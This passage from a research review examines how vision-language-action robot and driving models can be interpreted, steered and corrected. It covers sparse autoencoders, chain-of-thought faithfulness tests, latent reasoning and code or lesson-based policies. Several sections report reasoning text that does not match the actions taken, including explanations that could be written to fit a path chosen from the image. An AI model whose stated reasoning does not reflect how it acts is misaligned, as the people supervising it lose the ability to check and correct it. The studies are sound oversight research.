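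Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why VLAs fail when objects move. Their experiment doesn't fully support that explanation. They overwrote activations in the last two of the expert's 18 layers, where the movement is almost fully computed, so it isn't surprising that the arm repeated it. Without the inserted activations, the same policy moved the arm to the object's new position.

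VLAs also appear brittle. On one benchmark, for example, slightly moving the objects reduced OpenVLA and π0 to 0% success and π0.5 to at most 38%. The replacement tests give better evidence of where the goal is stored. In four of the five models, editing the vision-language part at the instruction's position made the robot pursue the right goal without any instruction. In SmolVLA, a small open VLA, inserting activations into the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while inserting them into the vision-language part usually made it stall. Failures can therefore arise in the action expert even when the goal is present earlier in the network.

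*VLA-Trace* (2026) gives a general caution about a related method, which cuts connections inside the network. Cutting a connection tests whether it is necessary, but the resulting failures need not resemble those in normal use.

### Steering with individual neurons

Steering uses the same kind of change to control the robot. Häon and colleagues worked with the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

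FFN(x) = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + …

Each fᵢ is a neuron's activation, which scales wᵢ, the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the layer's output. The researchers infer what a vector represents from the words it makes more probable. If these are words such as "fast" and "quick", they treat the neuron as representing speed. They then hold the activations of a group of such neurons at a fixed value. Setting a neuron's activation to 10 when it would normally be 0.5 adds 9.5 times that neuron's vector to the layer's output.

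They tested this with OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks, with ten attempts per task for each setting. Neurons associated with "fast" moved the gripper 28% farther on average than those associated with "slow", and up to 149% farther in some settings. A word learned from web text can thus affect how a robot moves. But distance moved does not show whether the robot completed its task, and a faster arm may miss the object.

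This method needs no extra data because the fixed vectors are already among the model's weights. If it worked reliably, an engineer could slow a robot down near people without collecting slow demonstrations. Häon's group also tried it on a real arm after fine-tuning on 120 demonstrations for speed and 75 for height. Those demonstrations mixed fast and slow movements, or high and low ones, without labels. The real-arm experiments therefore test whether steering can select a style that people have demonstrated, not whether it can replace missing demonstrations.

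### Sparse autoencoders and their hidden errors

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these by representing each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. It learns by rebuilding the original vector from those features. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) expanded OpenVLA's vectors of 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, of which about 64 could be active at once.

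In a language model, researchers can often name a feature from the text that activates it. Robot movements don't come with words, so Jin's group looked for features that respond at important moments:

1. Reduce each recorded path of the gripper to the few points needed to redraw it closely. These points often mark events such as a grasp or a release.
2. Group similar points within each task by image, robot state and time.
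3. Score every feature by whether its activation spikes, rises or falls at those events.
4. Weaken or strengthen the highest-scoring features while the robot acts.

They also replaced the policy's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without editing any features, to check whether the policy still worked:

| Part of the model | Variance explained | Normal success | Success with reconstruction |
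|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68% | 35% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 16 | 99.6% | 97% | 96% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96% | 97% |

In OpenVLA, the 0.1% missing from the autoencoder's reconstruction was enough to make the policy fail. A small error can shift a movement to the wrong one of its 256 levels, and the arm typically stopped and didn't restart. Someone who studied only the reconstructed activations would have been studying a model that couldn't do the task. π0.5 produces continuous movements and tolerated the errors, but Grant's group found that averaging its activations over the 50 movements in a chunk before applying the autoencoder cut success from 90% to 3%.

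Features that matched events had the strongest effects in OpenVLA, where suppressing a single one could measurably lower success. In π0.5, editing single features in the vision-language part did almost nothing, while the action expert collapsed under nearly every scoring method the team tried. If removing a feature stops the robot, that shows the feature is important but doesn't explain how the robot chooses an action. The events are also defined separately for each task, so a label that fits a feature in one task may not fit it in another.

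### Using features to choose training data

An ordinary autoencoder feature has one number, its strength. A gripper's position has three, so the autoencoder has to split it among many features that each cover a small region. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gives each feature a block of several numbers, usually three, so one feature can show both that the gripper is present and where it is. The researchers trained these block features on about 52 million activations from 45,344 stored episodes, which required a lot of computing but no new robot trials.

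To test the features, the researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket and edited the activations for that object's name to resemble those for another object. The robot completed the redirected task in 93% of 60 attempts with block features, compared with 75% with an ordinary autoencoder. But when the researchers edited the image instead of the name, the ordinary autoencoder transferred better to new situations. They also had to search for a new set of features for each pair of objects and each direction of the swap.

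The same work includes an unusually direct attempt to use interpretation to change what a robot learns from its data. The researchers labelled 81 moments in which π0.5 was recovering from a failed grasp and 25 in which a grasp had succeeded. One block feature was active in 56 of the recoveries and none of the successes. They used this feature to search 74,604 demonstrations in DROID and found recoveries in 4,866. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on DROID but ignored the model's errors on any chunk of movements that overlapped a recovery, which removed 1.38% of the training signal.

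To see whether the policy had failed to learn recovery, they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. They compared the feature with other ways of choosing about the same amount of data:

| How the ignored data was chosen | Time to reopen the gripper | Success in normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ignored | 3.1 s | 90% |
| At random | 4.3 s | 100% |
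| Similarity to labelled recoveries | 3.5 s | 100% |
| Average difference in activations | 5.0 s | 65% |
| Estimated influence on recovery | 5.7 s | 100% |
| Block feature | 12.9 s | 100% |

The reopening times in the table are averages over 15 trials per method. Elsewhere the paper reports an increase from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds over five trials, so the exact size of the effect is unclear, but both sets of figures show a long delay. Normal performance didn't suffer, though each success rate comes from only 20 attempts. The feature evidently identified the data responsible for one behaviour much more precisely than the alternatives did.

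This reduced the human labelling to 106 moments, whereas finding the recoveries by eye would have taken more than 400 hours, assuming 20 seconds per demonstration. The simpler methods could use the same labels, so the feature's advantage over them was accuracy. The feature might also find some of the mistakes that people marked by hand for π0.7.

The experiment doesn't show that interpretation reduces the number of demonstrations or robot trials a policy needs. It was designed to remove a useful skill, and every version of the policy still trained on 73,112 demonstrations, using 32 high-end graphics processors. A direct test would train one policy on a small set of demonstrations chosen using features and another on a random set of the same size, then compare how many demonstrations each policy needs to reach a given success rate.

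## Robots that reason in words before acting

Developers can train a VLA to write out its reasoning in ordinary words before each movement, instead of interpreting its activations after training. Language models often solve harder problems when they write intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts this technique to robots. Its version, embodied chain-of-thought, adds text about where things are and how the arm should move.

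### From a plan to a movement

The model writes the same six items in the same order every time. This trace is adapted from one of the team's examples, with invented coordinates:

| Item | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the carrot in the red bowl |
| Plan | Go to the carrot, grasp it, go to the bowl, let go |
| Subtask | The carrot is in the gripper, so go to the bowl |
| Movement | The bowl is to the right, so move right |
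| Gripper | Pixel (112, 87) |
| Objects | Carrot: box from (104, 80) to (125, 96); bowl: box from (170, 90) to (215, 130) |

It then outputs the seven numbers that OpenVLA uses to describe a movement.

To train the model, the team needed such text for 60,000 recorded demonstrations, or about 2.5 million steps, and generated it automatically in seven days. Existing vision models described each scene and drew boxes around the objects, and a language model wrote the plan. A program derived the movement label from where the arm went over the next four steps. The method therefore needed no new demonstrations, robot trials or human labels.

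The text could help during training, because the network learns from each recorded step where the objects are and what stage the task has reached, as well as which movement the person made. It could also help while the robot is working, because the network writes, for example, that the bowl is on the right before it chooses a movement.

Zawalski's group compared their model with a version of OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations without the reasoning text. They ran 314 real-robot trials per policy, many with unfamiliar objects or instructions. Success rose from 44% to 66% with a familiar camera view and from 30% to 64% with an unfamiliar one, an average gain of 28 percentage points. A version that wrote only about subtasks reached 48% with both views. Much of the gain therefore came from the text about positions and movements.

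The text also helped people diagnose failures. In one failed attempt to pick up a screwdriver, the trace showed that the model had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. On three of the hardest tasks, the researchers let a person interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the trace to fit the remark, and the robot continued from the new text. The success rate rose from 32% to 80%. Correcting the robot with a sentence takes far less effort than steering the arm by hand, though someone still has to watch it.

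Zawalski and colleagues acknowledged that the model could write one plan and carry out another. They found that the text often matched the robot's movements, but a match doesn't prove that the text influenced the movements.

### Which words help

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) re-examined the method on a much larger scale, with reasoning text for 978,743 recorded attempts. The researchers first tested each kind of text separately on a simulated benchmark. The table shows how much each kind changed the success rate, in percentage points. Without reasoning text, the success rate was 19.0% with no robot pretraining and 25.2% with it.

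| Text the model learned to write | No pretraining | Pretraining with machine-made labels | Same, with text left out at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Next movement | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Path to follow in the image | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Boxes around objects | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Everything | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

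Describing the movement helped by itself, but describing the goal or the plan helped only when the text also described the movement. Zawalski's full traces in 2024 added movements, gripper positions and boxes all at once, so the movement text may have produced most of the gain reported there.

The large drops in the third column come from unreliable labels. In the simulator, the researchers could replay each attempt and obtain nearly exact positions. For real recordings, they relied on object detectors, whose bounding boxes shift between almost identical frames, so the network has to learn different answers for them. Randomly leaving the reasoning text out of some training examples removed most of the drop.

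When the model had to write its text before each action, adding a second, third and fourth reasoning dataset gradually made it worse, until it scored 2 to 4 points below a model that was not pretrained on reasoning data. Every action depended on all the text before it, so a mistake in a bounding box or a plan could carry over into the movement.

The researchers therefore built ERVLA, which learns from reasoning text but can act without writing any. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies the camera, lighting, layout and instructions, ERVLA succeeded 86.9% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without the text. Its performance improved steadily with more reasoning data. The advantage was less clear on real robots, where ERVLA averaged 55% and π0.5 averaged 53% across 20 tasks with five attempts each. ERVLA did better, however, when instructions described an object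 indirectly.

The study's results support its conclusion that reasoning helps only when its labels are reliable, it is relevant to the action, and training integrates it into the network's representations. But the best way to use the reasoning text does not require the working robot to write anything for people to read.

### Text that helps and text that explains

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the policy chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. A driving model might learn more about traffic from writing "slow down for the cyclist" during training, yet choose its speed from the image without using the sentence.

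Alpamayo is a family of driving models from NVIDIA that write a short justification before planning a path. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared the text from versions of the model before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned a better path even when its text was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. The researchers call the link between the quality of the text and the quality of the path inconclusive, which seems right for 200 scenes split into several groups, but better driving is at least not good evidence of better explanations.

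A stronger test is to change the reasoning text and keep everything else the same. Trinh, Azam and colleagues did this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) with DeepThinkVLA, a robot model that writes its reasoning before each batch of ten actions. They used ten simulated tasks set in the same scene, so the image alone doesn't show what the robot should do.

With correct instructions, the robot succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. When the instruction named the wrong object, the model's reasoning followed the error and success fell to 11.5%. The researchers then kept the wrong instruction but replaced the reasoning with what the model would have written for the correct one, updating it every ten steps. Success rose to 59.3%, and all ten tasks improved. The correct goal could reach the robot only through the replaced text, so the text must have influenced its movements.

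The repair was only partial. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that success would end up 5 to 15 points below normal, but it ended up 38 points below. The instruction still named the wrong object, which may have drawn the robot toward it. Wrong reasoning text can also mislead the robot, and the researchers didn't test the wrong instruction without any reasoning, so some of the recovery may have come from removing bad text rather than supplying good text.

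Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, got a very different result from the same model, DeepThinkVLA. They trained a separate network, TRUST, to predict from a partly written trace whether the finished text would be correct, and used its predictions to steer the model's choice of words. With steering, the model's statements about whether the robot was holding something were correct 90% of the time, up from 69%. Task success barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3% over 1,509 simulated attempts.

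In a smaller test of 100 attempts per condition, the success rate was 86% with the model's own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. All these differences could be due to chance.

The two studies are compatible. In the first, the instruction was wrong, so the robot could get the right goal only from its reasoning. In the second, the instruction was correct and the robot could work out its goal without the reasoning. DeepThinkVLA apparently uses its reasoning text to identify which object to act on, but does not reliably use it to decide what to do with that object.

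The robot's statements about its gripper often didn't match what the gripper did next. When the robot announced a grasp or a release, the gripper moved in the stated direction during the next batch of actions 9% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 15% of the time, and hardly moved the other 76% of the time. Some of the cases with little movement may not be errors, since a robot can announce a grasp while it is still approaching the object. Early announcements are less likely to explain the movements in the opposite direction.

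TRUST steers the written reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, without changing the model's weights. It raised the share of correct reasoning from 76% to 90%. On the 300 simulated scenes where the car had strayed farthest from the recorded human path, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Since only the text changed, the text must have affected the driving. Over all 888 scenes, though, the fall in collisions was small enough to be due to chance. TRUST also made each decision take about 81% longer.

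Someone who wants to correct a robot through its text must therefore first test that particular model. Karnik and colleagues propose measuring separately whether the reasoning can be corrected and whether a correction changes the action as intended.

### Training for consistency

Foutter's group also tried to make reasoning more faithful through training. In their driving model, an observation o leads to a description of the scene z₁, a justification z₂, a named manoeuvre z₃ and finally a path a. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, the description should mention the tree, the justification should be that the next lane is clear, the manoeuvre should be a lane change, and the path should move into that lane. They call a trace consistent if it passes five checks:

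F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

Each R is 1 if the two items agree and 0 if they don't, so F is zero if any check fails. The last check compares the path directly with the justification, in case the manoeuvre's name is too vague to reveal a mismatch.

People can't check every trace during training, so the team trained a network called Pinocchio to estimate the probability c that each pair agrees. Its training labels came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95% of examples, depending on the check. The driving model then earns reward for staying close to the human driver's path and for a high log c on each check. A c of 0.9 lowers the reward by 0.11 and a c of 0.1 lowers it by 2.3, so one clear contradiction reduces the reward more than many small doubts combined.

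On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where Pinocchio's model had not trained, 61% of its outputs were consistent overall, compared with 43% for a model trained only to follow the human path and 58% for one trained to match expert reasoning. Its path error was about 4% higher than that of the model trained only on paths. The gain in consistency may be somewhat overstated, because Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the final results, so a model that learned Gemini's mistakes would still score well.

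The team also tested rare events by using an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 ordinary scenes. The strictest score counted only cases where the model mentioned the hazard and responded because of it. Pinocchio's model scored 7.6% and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 4.6%, so the paper claims a response 1.6 times better. With 66 scenes, that is about five successes against three, and the difference could easily be chance.

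The planned paths alone give somewhat stronger evidence. Pinocchio's model responded appropriately in 32% of scenes, compared with 24% for the model trained only on paths and 15% for Alpamayo 1.5. All the models still missed most of the hazards.

Consistency is also weaker than faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful policy would pass all five checks, but an unfaithful policy can pass them too. It could choose its path from the image and then write an explanation to match. Pinocchio can therefore detect some false explanations, but it can't confirm that an explanation is true.

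### Checking the plan at run time

Engineers can also compare the text with the movement just before the robot acts. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called SEAL for cases where the plan is right but the movement is wrong. For example, after writing that it will pick up the soup, the model might reach for the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, one of the paper's models wrote a correct plan every time, so all its failures came from the movements.

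SEAL works in three stages:

1. The model writes the next step of its plan and proposes ten different sequences of movements for it.
2. A simulator predicts how the scene will look after each sequence.
3. GPT-4o compares the predicted image with the written step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

SEAL requires no further training of the robot model. On new combinations of familiar tasks, its success rate was up to 15 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods. When the researchers changed the background and camera angle, SEAL succeeded 45% of the time, at least 17 percentage points more than any alternative. However, if none of the ten proposals is good, SEAL can't produce a better one.

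SEAL also had a large advantage in the tests. Its predictions were nearly perfect because it made them with copies of the simulator in which the robot was acting. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings. Building either would take data not included in SEAL's results, and a wrong prediction could lead SEAL to allow a bad movement.

The paper describes the mismatch between plan and outcome as a lack of faithfulness, but SEAL requires the movement to satisfy the plan without revealing why the model proposed it. For someone supervising a robot, that requirement may be more useful than a faithful explanation, because it makes a readable sentence limit what the arm can do, whatever happens inside the network.

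### The cost of writing

Reasoning in words slows a robot's decisions. OpenVLA generates 7 tokens for each movement, while the 2024 reasoning model generated about 350. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of 0.3 to 0.5 decisions a second for policies of that kind, compared with 3 to 4 for the same design without reasoning. At the slower rates, at least two seconds pass between decisions, and a plug can jam well within that time. Zawalski's group kept the plan and subtask fixed for five steps at a time, but this made the policy only 24% faster.

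A more drastic solution is to train the policy on written reasoning but skip the writing when the robot acts, as ERVLA does. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) found that this made policies about three times faster and kept most of the benefit of reasoning. On a real robot arm, though, policies that wrote out their full reasoning still performed best.

Lu's group ran a more tightly controlled comparison, training three versions of the same model on each benchmark. The first learned without reasoning text. The second wrote out its reasoning and used it to choose movements. The third, TacitVLA, learned to write the same text, but the part of the network that produces movements never had access to the text the model generated.

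| Simulated test | No reasoning text | Movement uses the new text | TacitVLA | Delay when using the text | TacitVLA's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% | 495 ms | 147 ms |
| Driving | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 269 ms | 127 ms |
| Counting tasks | 79.0% | 86.7% | 89.5% | 220 ms | 127 ms |
| Pressing a button a set number of times | 7.7% | 73.3% | 74.3% | 236–294 ms | 169–171 ms |

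TacitVLA did about as well as the version that used its written reasoning, so the benefit came from what the network learned during training. The text adds no new information because the model writes it from images and an instruction it already has. On LIBERO-Plus, each batch of movements lasts 250 ms, and a policy that takes 495 ms to produce the next batch can't keep up.

The 2025 result on a real arm is a reason for caution, since the driving and manipulation scores in the table all come from simulators. But if TacitVLA's result holds on real robots, reasoning text can reduce the need for demonstrations without giving a reader any information about the current decision. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model could still write out its reasoning for people to read while the arm is moving. That text could be accurate, but by design it would not have influenced the movement it accompanies.

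In the tasks in the last two rows of the table, by contrast, the model adds each completed subtask to a written list that it reads before later movements. The image doesn't show how many times the robot has pressed the button, so the policy has to get the number from the list. Someone who reads the list sees the information the policy relies on, and correcting a wrong entry should change what the robot does next. Text is most likely to be faithful in cases like this, where the policy can't get the same information anywhere else. The model can add entries while the arm is moving, so the list causes no delay.

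### Reasoning in latent states

Other developers have replaced the words with latent states, as Astribot did in Lumo-2. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that words have other problems besides being slow. "Move the carrot to the bowl" still applies through many batches of movements, so it does little to help the robot choose the next one. Words are also a poor way to record exact positions and forces.

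Their model produces a short series of vectors, called thoughts, and uses them to generate the movements. To discourage the model from encoding thoughts in a way that only it can use, training requires a second, slowly updated copy to predict the right movements from the same thoughts. On two real robots, the model completed 40.4% and 26.3% more subtasks on average than π0.5. The comparison doesn't include a version of the same model that reasons in words, so it can't show how much of the gain came from leaving words out.

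*Think Less, Act Early* (2026) compares latent and written reasoning. With about 144 ms per decision, its latent model succeeded 98.3% of the time, while written reasoning succeeded 78.8% of the time. A policy without reasoning succeeded 91.2% of the time, taking 92 ms per decision. The time limit cut the written reasoning short, so the test shows that unfinished written reasoning can be worse than none. It doesn't show that written reasoning is worse when it has time to finish.

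In exchange for this speed, people lose the ability to see that the robot has mistaken a hammer for a screwdriver and to correct it with a sentence. The second copy in Continuous Reasoning checks that the thoughts are useful to another network, but this doesn't make them readable to a person. *Think Less, Act Early* uses probes to show that its latent states contain information about geometry and task progress, though the policy may not use that information.

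Written reasoning can still help train such models. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) starts with explicit text and moves the reasoning in stages into latent states. The robot therefore benefits from readable labels during training, even though the finished policy doesn't write out its reasoning.

Some designs translate the latent reasoning back into words. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) compresses a long written plan into a few latent vectors, which guide the robot's movements. A separate language model can turn the same vectors into a description for people. The paper acknowledges that this description is sometimes plausible but wrong, and notes that such errors don't affect the robot because its movements come straight from the vectors. For the same reason, correcting the description would not change what the robot does.

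Two systems that don't control robots take the idea further. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains a single vision-language model both to reason in latent states and to translate them into words. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) lets people decode a language model's plan at any stage without interrupting its reasoning, because the decoded text never goes back into it.

Like the decoded images from a world model, a translation of the latent plan into words doesn't show which part of the latent state determined the action, and the language model may fill gaps with plausible guesses. Engineers could check the translation by changing the target object in the latent plan. If the description changes but the arm still reaches for the first object, the movement doesn't depend on what the words describe.

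## Keeping what a robot learns in demonstrations, code or written notes

In TacitVLA's button-pressing task, the robot got its count from a written list instead of the image. A robot can also save what it learns about a new task as a recording, a program or a written lesson, without retraining its networks. A person can then open the saved file and correct or delete it. But a network that nobody can read still has to select, write or interpret the file's contents.

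### Replaying a single demonstration

*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) describes Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer (MT3), a method that teaches a robot by storing demonstrations and replaying them. MT3 splits each task into two phases. During alignment, the gripper moves along any path to a good starting position near the object. During interaction, it manipulates the object, for example by pushing in a plug, and the exact motion matters. People record only the interaction.

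Given an instruction, MT3 works as follows:

1. Match the words of the instruction to find every stored demonstration of the same skill, such as opening a bottle.
2. Use a network to turn the object's three-dimensional shape and position into a vector, and pick the demonstration with the most similar vector.
3. Estimate how the object's position differs from the demonstration, and shift the gripper's starting position to match.
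4. Move the gripper there with a motion planner, then replay the recorded velocities.

The third step is a single multiplication:

T_test = T_δ · T_demo

T_demo is the gripper's position and orientation at the start of the demonstration, and T_δ is the shift and rotation of the object since then. If the socket is now 20 cm farther left and turned by 30 degrees, the gripper's starting position moves and turns with it. The recorded velocities are relative to the gripper, so the push still goes into the socket.

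The team recorded one demonstration for each of 1,000 tasks in 17 hours, or about a minute per task. The robot then attempted each task twice, among other objects and under varied lighting, and succeeded 78.25% of the time. On 100 further tasks with new objects of familiar kinds, it succeeded 68% of the time. RT-1, by comparison, used about 175 demonstrations per task. However, MT3's tasks were simple in that each involved a single interaction with one object, and the robot started with any tool it needed already in its gripper.

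### Where end-to-end imitation might catch up

Dreczkowski's group ran a controlled comparison of MT3 with other methods, giving each between 1 and 50 demonstrations per task. The main alternative was a single network that learned the whole movement by behaviour cloning. MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than any other method did with 50.

Some of this advantage comes from splitting the task into two phases rather than from readability, since the split helped even when an opaque network learned each phase. Replacing either network with a stored demonstration raised the average success rate further.

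The ranking didn't change within the tested range. The team expects the single network to overtake MT3 eventually, because methods that split the task levelled off near 50 demonstrations while the network was still improving quickly. MT3 can replay only one recording at a time. If a new jug needs a tilt halfway between two recorded ones, MT3 has to use one or the other, whereas a network could learn to interpolate.

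When the researchers spread 150 demonstrations over 50 tasks instead of 10, adding more objects, MT3 got worse at the tasks it had been shown. It more often had to choose between a recording of the right object in a very different position and one of a different object in a similar position. The single network improved, performing about as well as it had with 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks. MT3 was still ahead, but these results suggest that the single network would overtake it sooner if the demonstrations were more varied.

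In the first experiment, each success rate came from only 36 attempts on familiar objects and 24 on unfamiliar ones. The comparison also leaves out VLAs, whose much larger pretraining might let them learn from equally few demonstrations.

### Programs written by a language model

A program can take measurements and choose between actions, which a recording can't. In Code as Policies, which Jacky Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, a language model writes the robot's policy as ordinary code that calls existing functions to find objects in images and move the arm. A program for inserting a plug might locate the socket, lower the gripper towards it and back off if the plug stops too early.

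*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) reports some of the best results so far on real robots. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 writes a program, runs it on the robot, studies what went wrong and revises it. The model can also ask a person to guide the arms through the task, or test a change in simulation. The researchers then freeze the program, which runs without the model. Across eight tasks, including packing shoes and removing a bottle cap, the frozen programs succeeded in 221 of 240 attempts (92.1%).

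People reset the scene for the robot's attempts at most ten times per task during development. That sounds extremely sample-efficient, but the limit excludes demonstrations and any attempts the robot made without needing a reset. The team also compared different kinds of help on one task, inserting a charger:

| Help during development | Success of the finished program | Development time |
|---|---|---|
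| Written advice on request | 60% | 5.9 hours |
| Advice and videos of human hands, on request | 73% | 3.8 hours |
| Advice and robot demonstrations, on request | 87% | 3.7 hours |
| Advice and robot demonstrations, all at the start | 53% | 7.2 hours |
| Advice, robot demonstrations and simulation, on request | 100% | 2.6 hours |
| Robot demonstrations, then refinement only in simulation | 0% | 3.5 hours |

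In the last case, the model adjusted its code to suit clean simulated images and depth readings. The real depth camera has blind spots at close range, and the program couldn't even grasp the plug. The other differences are less certain because the team developed only one program under each condition. Thirty attempts with a program measure its reliability but don't show whether the same help would produce a good program again.

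The functions a program calls also contain a good deal of human work. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models with different sets of functions. Success rates fell as basic functions, for tasks such as calculating joint angles, replaced ready-made ones for whole actions. Human experts using the same functions averaged 88.5% success after debugging their programs. No model matched that with its first program, although all 12 are older than Claude Opus 5.5.

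A fixed program can handle only the surprises its code allows for. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed programs with an agent that stays in control and writes new code as it goes. GPT-6 Astra wrote the code in both cases. The best fixed programs built a block pyramid in 1 of 10 attempts, while the live agent succeeded in all 10. On a simpler assembly task, the programs succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts and the agent in all 5. These programs did far worse than those in *ACE-CaP-0*, but the tasks and development methods were different.

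*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on five real-robot tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 41% with frozen programs and 88% when it acted live. The live attempts took a median of 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for the frozen programs. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about the same either way.

Live control also takes away some of an engineer's ability to review code before it runs. An engineer can read a frozen program before the robot moves, but a live agent decides on each step after seeing the result of the last one, so the engineer can usually read its code only after the arm has carried it out.

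### Lessons from the robot's own attempts

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Physical Experience*, also kept GPT-6 Astra in control, and stored what it learned as text. Their system, LEXP, chooses each action a from

a ~ π_θ(· | l, o, H, f)

where l is the instruction, o the current images and robot readings, H the history of recent actions and results, and f a short piece of advice. Ordinary training would change the weights θ. LEXP leaves them fixed and changes only the text and images that the model receives.

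A planner first divides the task into subtasks. After each movement, a separate call to a model compares the intended result with what the cameras show and writes advice for the next movement. The call can also save a lesson for later. Each lesson records what happened, when the lesson applies, which attempts support it and what remains uncertain. Old lessons can be replaced when new evidence appears.

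In one task, the robot had to move bread with tongs. On its first attempt, the bread sat between the shafts of the tongs and the camera had a poor view of the tips. The model first inspected the tips after 333 seconds, by pulling the tongs back and turning them, and LEXP saved a lesson about when to do this and what to check afterwards. In the next two attempts, the robot inspected the tips after 88 and 83 seconds, by moving the camera on its free arm instead. The robot may have learned to inspect the tips sooner, but three attempts are too few to rule out chance.

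The researchers gave each system three attempts at each of 12 tasks. They then removed parts of LEXP on three of the tasks, which involved moving bread, sorting items and searching drawers:

| System | All 12 tasks | Bread, sorting and drawers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra without history | 2 of 36 | 0 of 9 |
| With history | 19 of 36 | 3 of 9 |
| LEXP without stored lessons | not tested | 3 of 9 |
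| LEXP without the planner | not tested | 4 of 9 |
| Full LEXP | 23 of 36 | 7 of 9 |

Most of the improvement came from the raw history. The planner, advice and lessons together added a net four successes, which could easily be chance, and all of that gain came from the three tasks in the last column. On the other nine, LEXP and the history-only version each succeeded 16 times out of 27. The tests without lessons or a planner therefore cover the tasks where LEXP helped most, and probably overstate how much those parts would help on other tasks.

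LEXP needs no task-specific demonstrations and very few robot trials, but it relies on a model with enormous pretraining. Text saved by one model can at least help another. Jia's group had GPT-6 Astra save successful grasp settings, corrections and programs as it assembled parts. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, succeeded more often at the same task when given these files.

### What a person can check

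| Stored knowledge | What a person can inspect | What remains unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The chosen recording, its motion and the estimated position of the object | The networks that isolate the object, compare shapes and estimate its position |
| Program | Every line, every threshold and the values calculated while it runs | The networks that find objects, and the model that wrote the code |
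| Written lesson | Its text, its supporting attempts and the advice the robot received | The models that wrote the lesson, turned it into advice and chose the action |

With MT3, a user can overlay the recorded object on the current one and stop the robot if they don't line up. The user also knows what motion will follow, because the robot replays the recording. Neither of these shows why the network rated two objects as similar.

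A reader can follow a program's logic but has to trust the measurements it uses. In the *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), programs written by GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 targeted the wrong object in about 23% of attempts. A reader might find the cause if it is a faulty comparison in the code, but not if a perception network confused two objects.

Written lessons are the easiest of the three to read, but their effect on behaviour is the hardest to trace. A recorded motion determines how the arm moves, and editing code can directly change what the robot does, but a written lesson affects behaviour only if the model uses it. LEXP prompts the model to record how each lesson applies to the next movement. Because the model also writes this record, it may not reflect how the model chose the movement, as with other written reasoning.

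In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered agents' notes to test whether the agents used them. They studied 13 language models in nine environments, including one with simulated household tasks. Agents usually did much worse when the researchers removed or replaced detailed records of past attempts, but altering the condensed lessons often changed little. One web-browsing agent stored only lessons. Removing them lowered its success rate, but replacing their text with meaningless symbols had almost no effect.

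If a robot behaved like that agent, correcting a false lesson might have no effect. Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem partly to vague lessons, and LEXP's lessons are more specific. But Zeng's group removed lessons without testing false or irrelevant replacements, so their results don't show that the robot used the lessons' content. The large benefit from LEXP's raw history fits Zhao's findings.

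Success depends on the model reading the text as well as on the text itself. When Zeng's group gave other models the same kind of history, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 11 of 36 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

### Poor matches, wrong lessons and slow reactions

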